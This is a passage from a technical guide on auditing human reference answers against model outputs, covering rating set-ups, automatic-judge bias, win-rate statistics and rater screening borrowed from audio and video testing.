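Asking for one overall preference is quick, but it leaves each rater to decide how to weigh an awkward phrase against a missing fact, so two careful raters can notice the same things and choose differently.

Separate ratings make the trade-off visible, as the over-edited translation in the parity dispute showed, but a rater's objection on one criterion can lower the scores on others. One of Zouhar and colleagues' professional annotators objected to a single word in a headline about a Spider-Man film. The objection concerned meaning at most, but the annotator gave the segment 3 out of 6 for terminology, grammar, meaning, style and overall quality. Läubli and colleagues avoided this spillover by giving the two questions to different people and hiding the source from those who judged the English.

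Asking raters to mark individual errors gives the most detail. In the version of MQM that Freitag and colleagues used, a translation loses 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. Human translators working from Chinese lost fewer points than the machines for mistranslation (1.69 per segment against 3.22), but more for omissions (0.65 against 0.51) and additions (0.11 against 0.03). Unlike a win rate alone, this breakdown lets an auditor see that omissions are a weakness and ask for references with fewer of them.

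The weights are a convention, however. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. Nobody established that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one. A reference with one serious omission gets the same score as one with five clumsy phrases, even though a reader might firmly prefer one over the other.

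*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares three set-ups on WMT's 2023 news texts. In pointwise MQM, professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked errors in two translations of the same text shown together. In side-by-side ranking, they only said which translation was better and whether it was much better. The same three people judged each text under all three set-ups. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree.

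| | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Showing the translations together helped most when raters also had to mark errors. Raters who only ranked the translations agreed barely more than those using pointwise MQM, but Song and colleagues estimate that ranking costs about a third less.

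The low tie rate of pointwise MQM partly reflects noise rather than precision. When two Chinese–English translations shared an error, raters who saw one translation at a time marked it the same way in both only 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw the two side by side. For English–German, the figures were 45% and 79%. If a reference and a model output make the same mistake and the rater penalizes only one of them, the other is wrongly favored.

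In one English–German comparison of the human reference with GPT-4, the same translators reading the same texts supported different conclusions depending on the set-up. The reference came out ahead in all three set-ups, significantly so in pointwise MQM (p = 0.037) and ranking (p = 0.027), but in side-by-side MQM the two were practically level (p = 0.412). Perhaps raters liked qualities in the reference that an error count doesn't capture. The comparison covered only 104 segments, and the pointwise ratings dated from a year before the others, so the raters' judgement may have changed in the meantime.

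For most audits, a sensible default is to have professionals rank the answers side by side, with one question about fidelity and another about how the answer reads. Marking errors side by side is worth the extra money on a subset of items, particularly those where raters preferred the model output to the reference.

### Expert raters for professional work

Blind comparison has a long tradition in translation, and it also works for other skilled jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, applies it to office work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts in the field then compared a human deliverable with a model's, without labels showing which was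 which. Because the human deliverable is a reference in the sense used here, every GDPval score is also the result of a reference audit.

In the first version of the paper *GDPval* (2025), experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's on 47.6% of tasks. This figure counts ties as successes. If a tenth of the comparisons had been ties, the model would have won about 42% of the rest. Models have improved a great deal since. By December 2025, Arora was discussing a win rate of 70.9% against professionals in *GDPVAL* (2025), a review that also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

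The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content, and according to the paper, experts may have guessed where some of the work came from. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Appearance may also have influenced the experts. The paper notes that Claude did especially well on aesthetics, such as document formatting. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 14% on plain text but 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. The tasks also differed by file type, so layout is not the only possible explanation. A team that wants to train on such deliverables could measure the effect of layout by having experts judge content and presentation separately, or by showing them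 the same content in a plain layout.

### What automatic judges can do

Experts are expensive, so teams are tempted to replace them with software. Patwardhan and colleagues themselves released 220 of the GDPval tasks with a public automated grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to compare the AI system's work with the expert's. The researchers hide which work is whose, balance the order in which the two appear, and give the judge the task's grading rubric. As a check, they compared three judge models from different companies, and pairs of judges agreed on 72% to 77% of cases.

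That agreement is limited evidence that the judges are right. If two judges each call the AI's work a success 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance alone, so an observed 75% would give a kappa of only 0.22. More importantly, agreement among judges doesn't show that any of them agrees with the experts. If all three favor the same features of machine writing, they will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

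Such a shared preference is likely, for a reason that *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* sets out. A reference-free metric assigns a score $M(x, y)$ to an output $y$ for an input $x$. For every input, some output scores highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

The metric is therefore equivalent to a text generator whose output is $\hat{y}$. No human reference can score higher than $\hat{y}$, however good it is, and outputs from models that resemble the metric's own model tend to score close to $\hat{y}$.

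Prism-src, a metric that scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, can score a wrong translation above a human one. One German sentence in the paper says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat. The human translation scored −1.6, and a translation saying that the man "has only one powerful cat" scored −0.4, which is better. Of a set of German-to-English systems from WMT's 2019 competition, only one scored below the human references. QuestEval, a metric for summaries, scored nearly all the models in two datasets above the human summaries.

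Those rankings prove bias only if the human texts were better, which is what a reference audit is supposed to test. The powerful cat example is stronger evidence, since anyone who knows German can see that the metric is wrong.

The bias was milder in COMET-QE, whose developers trained it on human ratings, including ratings of human translations, but it was still easy to exploit. Picking the candidate translations COMET-QE rated highest produced a score 38% above that of the best German-to-English competitor, but metrics that use a reference often rated translations picked this way as average or worse.

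The same reasoning applies to general language models used as judges. Their training pushes them toward a certain style, and they are likely to rate text in that style highly. Using a judge from a different developer than the comparator should help, but only partly, because models from different companies are trained on similar data. Xu and colleagues' metric-based win rates and no-reference scores for images call for the same caution.

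Human raters have biases too, but their biases differ, and a team can recruit people with other backgrounds to see whether the verdict changes. An automatic judge applies the same bias to every item, so scoring more items does not remove it.

Automatic judges are still useful for deciding what people should read first. Suppose a team has 10,000 references and a judge prefers the model's output on 2,000 of them. Experts compare the reference with the model's output for a random 200 of those and a random 200 of the remaining 8,000. If they prefer the model's output on 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, the model's estimated overall win rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%, or 30%.

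Without the random sample from the other 8,000 items, the results would have suggested that most references were worse than the model's outputs. The sample also shows how many worse references the judge missed. At a rate of 20%, about 1,600 of the references it did not flag would lose to the model's output, compared with about 1,400 of those it flagged. A team that replaced only the flagged references would leave over half of the worse references in its training data, and would also discard about 600 that were better than their replacements.

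## Computing the win rate and its uncertainty

When the raters have finished, the team computes a win rate from their choices and estimates how much chance could have affected it. In a hypothetical audit of 400 items, raters preferred the model's output on 212 and the reference on 148, and called the other 40 ties.

### Ties and the 95% interval

A common way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side:

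$$W = \frac{212 + 0.5 \times 40}{400} = 0.58$$

Dropping the ties instead gives 212/360, or 59%. Counting them as successes for the model, as GDPval's headline figures do, gives 63%. A model exactly as good as the reference would score more than 50% if ties counted as successes, but 50% by the other two methods.

A different 400 items would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to measure this uncertainty. Each item gets a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie or 0 for a loss. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

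$$\frac{212 + 40 \times 0.25}{400} - 0.58^2 = 0.555 - 0.336 = 0.219$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.219/400}$, or 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 53% to 63%. If the team repeated the audit many times with new items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate. Without the ties, the interval is 54% to 64%. Some papers use shorter error bars. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, plot one standard error, so a reader has to double their bars to get roughly a 95% interval.

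The two methods give similar win rates when 10% of comparisons are ties, but not when 94% are. *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?* (Kuznedelev, Startsev et al., 2024) compared image-enlarging models trained with and without an extra loss term. Raters preferred the model with the term on 5.0% of images and the model without it on 0.8%, and saw no difference on the rest. The model with the term has a win rate of 52% if ties count as half a win, or 86% if they don't count.

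Kuznedelev and colleagues reported no preference after splitting the ties evenly between the two sides and using a binomial test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as uneven. But this treats every tie as a coin flip, which adds noise that wasn't in the ratings. The percentages fit 12 wins, 2 losses and 226 ties in 240 comparisons. With the ties excluded, a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 12–2 only about 1.3% of the time. The extra term apparently helps on a few images and makes no visible difference on the others. Neither the 52% win rate with ties split nor the 86% with ties excluded shows this, so an audit should publish its wins, losses and ties separately.

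The formula also fails on small samples. If a dataset's professional stratum has only ten items and the model wins them all, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for datasets with fewer than a few hundred data points. Libraries such as the one in *evalci* (2026) compute intervals and tests from a table of per-item results, so teams don't have to program the alternatives themselves.

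### Several ratings of one item

If three raters had judged each of the 400 items, their 1,200 ratings would be less informative than ratings of 1,200 different items, because all three raters would probably mark down a reference that left out an important fact. Putting 1,200 ratings into the formula would lower the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.4, which would be too low. If the three raters always agreed, the 1,200 ratings would contain no more information than 400.

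The simplest solution is to average the ratings for each item and compute the standard error from the 400 averages. Miller gives a more general formula, the clustered standard error, which amounts to adding up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g} d_i\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between score $i$ and the overall average, $g$ is a group, such as the ratings of one item, and $n$ is the number of scores. A group can also be a document whose sentences share a topic and a translator. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the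 ratio was only 1.10, so a team has to calculate the adjustment for its own data.

Extra ratings per item also bring diminishing returns. Miller works this out for repeated answers from a model, but the same algebra applies to repeated ratings. In his example, the chance of success varies evenly across items from 0 to 1. A second rating of every item would then cut the variance by a third, and further ratings could never cut it by more than two thirds in total. Spending the same money on twice as many items would halve it. Repeated ratings are therefore a poor way to make the overall win rate more precise, although a team needs them to judge individual references or to measure how often raters agree.

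Raters have consistent tastes, so each rater's judgments form a group too. Suppose four raters in the invented audit judged 100 items each, and the model's win rates were 70%, 60%, 55% and 47%. The average is still 58%, but if the team wants to know what raters in general would prefer, it has a sample of only four, and the interval is 43% to 73%. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for each rater's behavior across items made differences harder to establish. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, by one metric the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

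### How many items to compare

A team should choose the number of items before it starts. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the true win rate and 50%. If each item has one rating and the team drops ties, the number it needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

The first 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when the two sides are equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin flip.

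Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 780 untied items. A rate of 60% takes about 195, and 52% takes 4,900. If raters call a tenth of the comparisons ties, getting 780 untied items takes about 870 comparisons. The invented audit, with 360 untied items, had an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57% or 58%, but could easily have missed one of 54%.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses a stricter constant, 2.63, which corresponds to 90% power. In its worked example, 50 trial comparisons of two chatbots give a win rate of 56%, so $\delta$ is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgments. But the 95% interval for those 50 comparisons runs from 42% to 70%, so the estimate of $\delta$ is very imprecise. It is safer to set $\delta$ to the smallest difference that would change the training decision. The paper also warns against concluding that the two sides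 are equal because a small study found no difference.

### Correcting for raters who choose wrongly

The earlier formula for raters who sometimes pick the worse answer, $W = qs + (1-q)f$, becomes solvable if they are right with the same probability $a$ whichever answer is better, so that $s = a$ and $f = 1-a$:

$$W = qa + (1-q)(1-a), \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{W + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

If raters are right 75% of the time, an observed win rate of 60% implies that the model is truly better on 70% of items, since (0.60 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.70. In the invented audit, the observed 59% becomes 68%, with an interval of 58% to 78%. This interval is twice as wide as the uncorrected one because the formula divides by 0.5.

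This correction assumes that one answer really is better on every untied item. It also assumes that the rater's accuracy doesn't depend on which side is better or on how hard the item is, and that the team knows that accuracy.

If raters like the model's style, the second assumption fails. Suppose they are right 85% of the time when the model is better, but only 65% of the time when the reference is. Their average accuracy on an even mix of items is still 75%, but an observed win rate of 60% gives $q$ = (0.60 − 0.35)/0.50, or 50%, so the model and the reference are each better half the time. The simple correction would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction, because it always moves a win rate further from 50%, and so it exaggerates the effect of any such bias.

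Difficulty affects the corrected win rate because raters can't be equally accurate on close and lopsided pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly treats an automatic judge's disagreement over two nearly equal answers as mostly unavoidable noise, and one over a lopsided pair as strong evidence of a mistake. Suppose raters are right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the model is truly better on 70% overall. If it is better on 80% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, correcting with the raters' average accuracy of 75% gives a win rate of 78%. If it is better on 60% of the easy items and 80% of the hard ones, the same correction gives 62%.

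Control items can measure $a$ if they are about as hard as the real comparisons. Agreement between raters can also help estimate $a$, because two raters who make independent errors agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training comparisons, which implies an accuracy of about 83%. With independent errors, a majority of three such labelers should agree with an equally accurate researcher about 78% of the time, and the observed figure was 77%. The labelers' errors therefore look independent, but this calculation can't detect a mistake the labelers share with the researchers who trained them.

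Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It allows a different accuracy for each side:

$$q = \frac{W - f}{s - f}$$

Their confidence interval also includes the uncertainty about $s$ and $f$, which can be the larger part. Suppose the invented team tested its raters on 120 comparisons with known answers, 60 favoring each side, and the raters got 45 of each 60 right. The estimate of $q$ stays close to 68%, but its interval now runs from 49% to 89%, so the result is no longer clearly above 50%, as it was before the correction.

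The gap $s - f$ shows whether the correction is worth attempting. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with $1/(s-f)^2$. Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's accuracy on one model and applying it to another. In a test on biology questions, one automatic judge had a gap of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In one case, sharing a single accuracy estimate between the models made the better model confidently appear worse. A team that changes its comparator should therefore measure its raters again.

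When experts have judged a random part of the sample and a cheaper judge has covered all of it, another method usually works better. It adjusts the experts' win rate according to how the cheaper judge's verdicts on the remaining items differ from its verdicts on the items the experts judged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested this on real win rates between chatbots, with human labels for 10% of the data. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. The adjusted intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but they were 27 to 30 points wide on average, which is still too wide to distinguish 60% from 50%.

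### Picking the best of several rivals

Suppose a team has outputs from four models and sets the highest-rated one for each item against the reference. Even if the reference and its rivals are equally good on average, the selected output will win most of the time. With $k$ rivals, each of the $k+1$ answers is equally likely to come first, so the reference comes first only $1/(k+1)$ of the time and the best rival beats it with probability

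$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

For four rivals, that is 80%. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the best of $n$ samples from a single model, and notes that ties lower the figure.

This 80% can come from chance or from real differences in quality. If the answers are all equally good and the ratings differ only by chance, the team has selected outputs that happened to get high ratings, and new raters would prefer them only half the time. If the quality of the answers varies from item to item, the selected outputs are better and will win again. Even then, the result doesn't show that the references are worse than typical model outputs, because the best of four other human answers would beat them just as often. A team can separate luck from quality by selecting outputs with one set of ratings and measuring the win rate with another.

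Choosing the best model by its average over the whole sample inflates the win rate much less than choosing separately for every item, because luck mostly cancels over the sample instead of helping on every item. If four models are all level with the references, each one's win rate over 400 untied items has a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of four independent win rates would be about one standard error above 50%, or between 52% and 53%. The inflation is even smaller when the models share the same references, because their win rates then move together.

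### Taking out the effect of length

To correct for the greater length of their preference-trained models' summaries, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices, using the identity of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1 - P(i \text{ beats } j)} = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \beta \log\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}$$

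Here $\alpha_i$ is the strength of system $i$, $\ell_i$ is the length of its summary and $\beta$ is the effect of length on raters. Setting the log ratio to zero leaves only the difference in strength, which converts back into a win rate. This step lowers the preference-trained models' win rates by about five points. Length also accounted for about a third of the larger model's lead over a model of the same size that had only copied references.

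Suppose that in the invented audit the model's outputs are 30% longer than the references and $\beta$ is 0.8. The win rate of 59% corresponds to log-odds of 0.36. Length contributes 0.8 × log 1.3, or 0.21. Subtracting this leaves 0.15, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

Correcting for length can go too far. If the longer answer won because it included a fact that the reference left out, the model deserves credit for the extra words. The result can also depend on the length chosen for the comparison. On the CNN/DM news data, the first three sentences of an article averaged 475 characters and a quality score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 314 characters and 5.54 for the references. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that shortening the opening sentences to 314 characters would lower their score to 5.68, a lead of 0.14. By their figures, extra length helped the references less, so lengthening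 the references to 475 characters would raise their score only to about 5.77 and leave the opening sentences ahead by 0.46.

### Comparing more than two candidates

Without the length term, the regression above is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to combine comparisons among many candidates. Each candidate has a score $s_i$, and the probability that one beats another depends only on the difference:

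$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

If the reference's score is fixed at zero, every other score estimates how strongly raters prefer that candidate to the reference. The model can also use indirect evidence. If model A beats the reference 59% of the time and model B beats A 60% of the time, the scores imply that B would beat the reference 68% of the time. This assumes that each candidate has a single strength that applies against all opponents. Raters might prefer B to A for style but prefer the reference to B for accuracy, so an audit should directly compare the reference with any model that might replace it.

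Rankings need a lot of data to become stable. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which ranks speech-synthesis systems for Indian languages, this took 100 to 200 raters. With 200 raters, it also took about 500 sentences to compare three systems and 1,000 to compare five or seven.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, add terms for each answer's length and position, count ties as one half, and compute intervals that treat all judgments of one prompt as a group. Randomizing positions keeps position bias from favoring either side, but their analysis shows that the bias still pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. By their formula, a model that would beat the reference 60% of the time without this bias wins only 54% of the time when the order is balanced. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, including the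 position term changed the top-ranked model under automatic judges from Anthropic's claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human votes also ranked first.

### Rare failures behind a good average

A win rate counts slightly better phrasing and a disastrous mistake equally. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that people may prefer the system that loses most comparisons if the other one sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose the model in the invented audit writes slightly smoother medical summaries than the references but gives a dangerous dose in eight of the 400. Few hospitals would want to use it, but its win rate could still be 58%.

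They propose showing people several outputs from each system and asking for the percentage chance that one system is better than the other, so each person decides how much a bad failure matters. In a test with 90 crowd workers, each person read stories written for five prompts by a human and by four sizes of GPT-3. Asking for this chance produced all five preferences the researchers expected from earlier work, while ratings on a five-point scale produced two.

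However, five examples are too few to reveal a rare failure. If 2% of a model's outputs contain a dangerous error, a person who reads five of them has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. An audit should therefore count severe errors separately, in both the reference answers and the model outputs, over the whole sample. Even if it finds none in 400 items, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.7%.

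## Deciding whether the reference or the rater is at fault

A win rate measures how often references lose to model outputs, but not whether the raters judged correctly. Engineers who test audio and video systems face the same question, because they also hide the original recording among the versions that people rate. When the original scores badly, audio testers attribute the score to listener error, while video testers have a method that accepts the score.

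### What audio and video testers do

The audio rule comes from MUSHRA, a listening test standardized by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for sound of intermediate quality, such as internet streams. In ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), listeners rate several processed versions of a recording from 0 to 100. Among these versions, the testers hide the unprocessed original and at least two "anchors", which are copies without the high frequencies. If a listener scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, the testers leave out that listener's ratings.

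This makes sense for MUSHRA because listeners can also play the labeled original whenever they like, and their task is to rate how far each version departs from it. The hidden copy is identical to the labeled one, so a listener who hears a difference between them is wrong. Even so, AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* notes that listeners may mark the original down because another version sounds so similar that they give that version the 100.

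The video method appears in ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), known as P.910, whose successor ITU approved in July 2026. Viewers rate one clip at a time from 1 to 5. As the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains, the source video is one of the clips, but nothing identifies it. The software company Fora Soft gives the formula that then compares each viewer's rating of a processed clip with the same viewer's rating of its source:

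$$DV = V_{\text{clip}} - V_{\text{source}} + 5$$

A result of 5 means the processed clip is as good as its reference. If a viewer gives the clip a 4 and the reference a 3, the result is 6, so a clip can score higher than its reference.

However, Fora Soft warns that a flawed source distorts every comparison made with it. A clip rated 3 gets an adjusted score of 3 if its source was rated 5, but an adjusted score of 5 if its source was also rated 3. Win rates have the same limitation, because a model can beat a poor reference with a mediocre answer.

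### Why excluding harsh raters would hide flawed references

In a reference audit, nobody knows beforehand that the reference is right, so the MUSHRA rule could remove the best raters. Suppose 25% of a dataset's references are flawed. Half the raters are careful and mark down 80% of the flawed ones, while the careless half mark down only 20%. Nobody marks down a sound reference. The careful raters therefore mark down 20% of all references, which is over the limit, so the team excludes them and keeps the careless raters, who mark down only 5%.

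The audit would then report that 5% of references scored badly, compared with 12.5% if every rating had counted. If every rater saw the same items, the reported figure could never exceed 15% under this rule, because the team would have excluded anyone who marked down more than 15% of the references.

In the Czech translation study, raters without translation experience were more generous than the professionals, even when a translation contained several mistakes. A rule that excluded harsh raters would therefore have tended to keep the inexperienced ones.

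MUSHRA testers also exclude listeners who score the better of the two standard anchors above 90 on more than 15% of recordings. But if more than a quarter of the listeners do this on the same recording, the testers suspect that the filtering barely degraded it, and they don't count those scores when deciding whom to exclude. MUSHRA has no such exception for the original.

A reference audit should set a threshold for how many raters must mark down a reference before anyone reviews it. Suppose 20 raters each wrongly mark down a sound reference 10% of the time, independently of one another. Six or more would do so for only about 1% of sound references, so a reference that six raters mark down deserves a closer look. However, raters with shared tastes could still mark down the same sound reference, and few audits can afford 20 raters per item.

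A team that needs to screen its raters can compare them with each other instead of with the reference. P.910 has an annex on screening viewers by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. This has a weakness too, since a lone expert's scores may correlate poorly with those of amateurs.

Excluding raters may not help much. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labelers with poorer agreement rates did not improve their reward model, and that keeping even low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. They had already dismissed their lowest-performing workers, though, so this is weak evidence about raters who don't try at all.

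When an individual score is far from the rest, ITU recommends finding out why, for example by questioning the listener or checking a recording of the session. If the score proves to be an error, testers may remove it but should report the removal. This is a better model for a reference audit than excluding raters by formula.

### Reading the comparisons

*Adjudication* means reading individual comparisons closely to decide why one side won. The team should draw random samples from the reference's wins and ties as well as its losses, because a flaw that is common in the losses may be just as common in the wins. If 45% of the losing references leave out something important and 45% of the winning ones do too, the omissions probably aren't why the references lost.

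The adjudicator needs the input and both answers, still without labels, but should not see the raters' verdict yet, because someone who knows that an answer lost will look harder for flaws in it. A practical order is to read the input, note what a good answer has to include, check every statement in both answers against the input, and write down the flaws. The adjudicator then looks at the verdict and any reasons the rater gave. Stiennon and colleagues' website had a space for such explanations, which took raters little time to write and can save the adjudicator a lot of guessing.

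The adjudicator then records one or more causes for each loss:

| Cause | What the adjudicator finds | Is the reference flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It leaves out something the task requires | Yes |
| Unsupported content | It states something that the input doesn't support | Yes, as an answer to this input |
| Another purpose | It suits readers who have different information or needs | Yes, for this task |
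| Damaged data | It is cut off, garbled or paired with the wrong input | Yes |
| Style | It has the right content, but raters preferred the other wording | Usually not |
| Rater error | It is the better answer, and the rater missed or misread something | Not necessarily |

A sound reference can also lose because the model's answer is even better, so a loss without a flaw isn't automatically the rater's mistake.

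Adjudicators should also record how serious each flaw is. Kim and colleagues sorted many of the errors that WMT's raters had marked in human references from 2022 to 2024. Small slips such as typos occurred about 143 times per thousand segments in the median language pair, but only 1% of them were major errors. Added content occurred about 22 times per thousand, and about half of those cases were major. Counting errors without recording their severity would make small slips look like the main problem with these references.

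Sorting errors by software is unreliable. Kim and colleagues tried to find wrong names among WMT's marked errors with simple rules, such as looking for a capitalized word in the marked text. Of the errors this rule picked out, 65% were wrong names in Hebrew-to-English translation, but none were in English-to-Spanish. A language model would presumably do better, but a team would have to check its accuracy separately for each language pair.

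Two people should adjudicate each comparison, first separately and then together. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed 73% of the time on one set of comparisons and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that gain may come from persuasion rather than greater accuracy, so the separate verdicts are worth keeping.

Sometimes neither the rater nor the answer is clearly at fault. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which labelers compared two summaries of a Reddit post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of the post but added that the author had doubts about trying on dresses, which isn't in the post. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and offending a future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. They may all have read carefully and disagreed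 about whether accuracy matters more than coverage. If many comparisons are like this, the team needs clearer instructions rather than new references or raters.

### Why news highlights lost to three copied sentences

Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the first three sentences of CNN/DM news articles to the human-written reference summaries by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale. Length explained only part of the gap. Because copying the opening sentences involves no summarizing, the researchers checked a sample of the judgments for labeler error.

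The labelers scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference in 20 of 143 comparisons, and scored the reference higher by a similar margin in only seven. If each of those 27 results were equally likely to favor either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, leaving out those 20 comparisons would raise the references' average relative score by about half a point. If the lead over the references in this sample was 0.69 points, as in the full results, it would shrink to about 0.2.

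That calculation overstates the effect of the worst references, because it removes the baseline's biggest wins but keeps its biggest defeats. Also excluding the reference's seven lopsided wins would raise the baseline's lead back to about 0.4. So the opening sentences probably had a modest advantage on ordinary articles too, and their greater length may explain some of it.

The researchers then looked at why the 20 references had done so badly. Thirteen left out a key point of the article, and ten added information that wasn't in it. Since these numbers add up to 23, at least three references had both faults. As many as seven could have had neither.

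Both faults probably come from how the dataset was made. The news sites often wrote these highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, so a highlight could skip the main news without confusing anyone. Because the dataset doesn't include the headlines, a labeler or a model in training sees a highlight that lacks the main point.

The added information may well have been true, but the labelers couldn't tell from the article. Their instructions also capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if it included anything, however small, that the text didn't mention. The low scores therefore followed from the instructions, and Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

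Their check wasn't independent, because they had trained the labelers themselves. They also report causes only for the 20 heavy losses, so it isn't clear how often the winning references had the same faults. Still, anyone can verify whether a fact appears in an article, so this is stronger evidence than another round of preferences.

The 20 cases are 14% of the sample, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 21%. If the sample is typical of the dataset's 287,113 training pairs, about 26,000 to 59,000 of the references would lose badly to three copied sentences.

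### Control items and what they prove

Control items test the raters without assuming that the references are good. *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used one on the same CNN/DM news data. Crowd workers read an article and scored six summaries from 1 to 5 for informativity, conciseness and readability. Four came from models, one was the article's reference, and one was a trap, a reference summary from a different article. If a worker gave the trap 3 or more for informativity, the researchers rejected the evaluation.

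This check is safer than the MUSHRA rule because the right answer doesn't depend on the quality of the dataset. A summary of another article is wrong here even if it describes its own article very well, so a worker can mark down every real reference and still pass.

With the trap in place, Hsu and colleagues' own model scored higher than the references for informativity (3.58 against 3.43) and readability (3.70 against 3.62), and lower for conciseness (3.40 against 3.61). The trap makes it less likely that these results came from people who hadn't looked at the article. But somebody clicking at random would still pass a single trap in 40% of evaluations, by giving it a 1 or 2. A worker could also pass by skimming the first paragraph, which is enough to see that a summary is about the wrong event, whereas noticing a missing key point takes a full reading. Hsu and colleagues mention that workers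 tended to skip the longest articles.

Kim and colleagues paired clean references with damaged copies, and raters chose the clean one 99.8% of the time. These pairs came closer to real errors. Any mistake already in the reference was in both versions, so the clean one was still better even when it wasn't perfect.

That design also makes the damage easy to find. If two texts are identical except for one name, the rater only has to check that name. But a reference and a model output may differ in nearly every phrase, which makes a wrong name harder to notice. The 99.8% also combines seven kinds of damage, including references in the wrong language, which raters are unlikely to miss.

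Strict controls don't guarantee that raters notice subtle faults. In *Prominence-Aware Artifact Detection and Dataset for Image Super-Resolution*, Molodetskikh, Malyshev and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers about distortions in enlarged photographs. Every 20 questions included four controls, and the researchers discarded all of a worker's responses if the worker got even one control wrong. They also collected judgments on 593 distortions that other researchers had marked in a laboratory, showing viewers the original beside the enlarged image with the area in question highlighted. Even so, in 48% of these cases most viewers didn't see a distortion.

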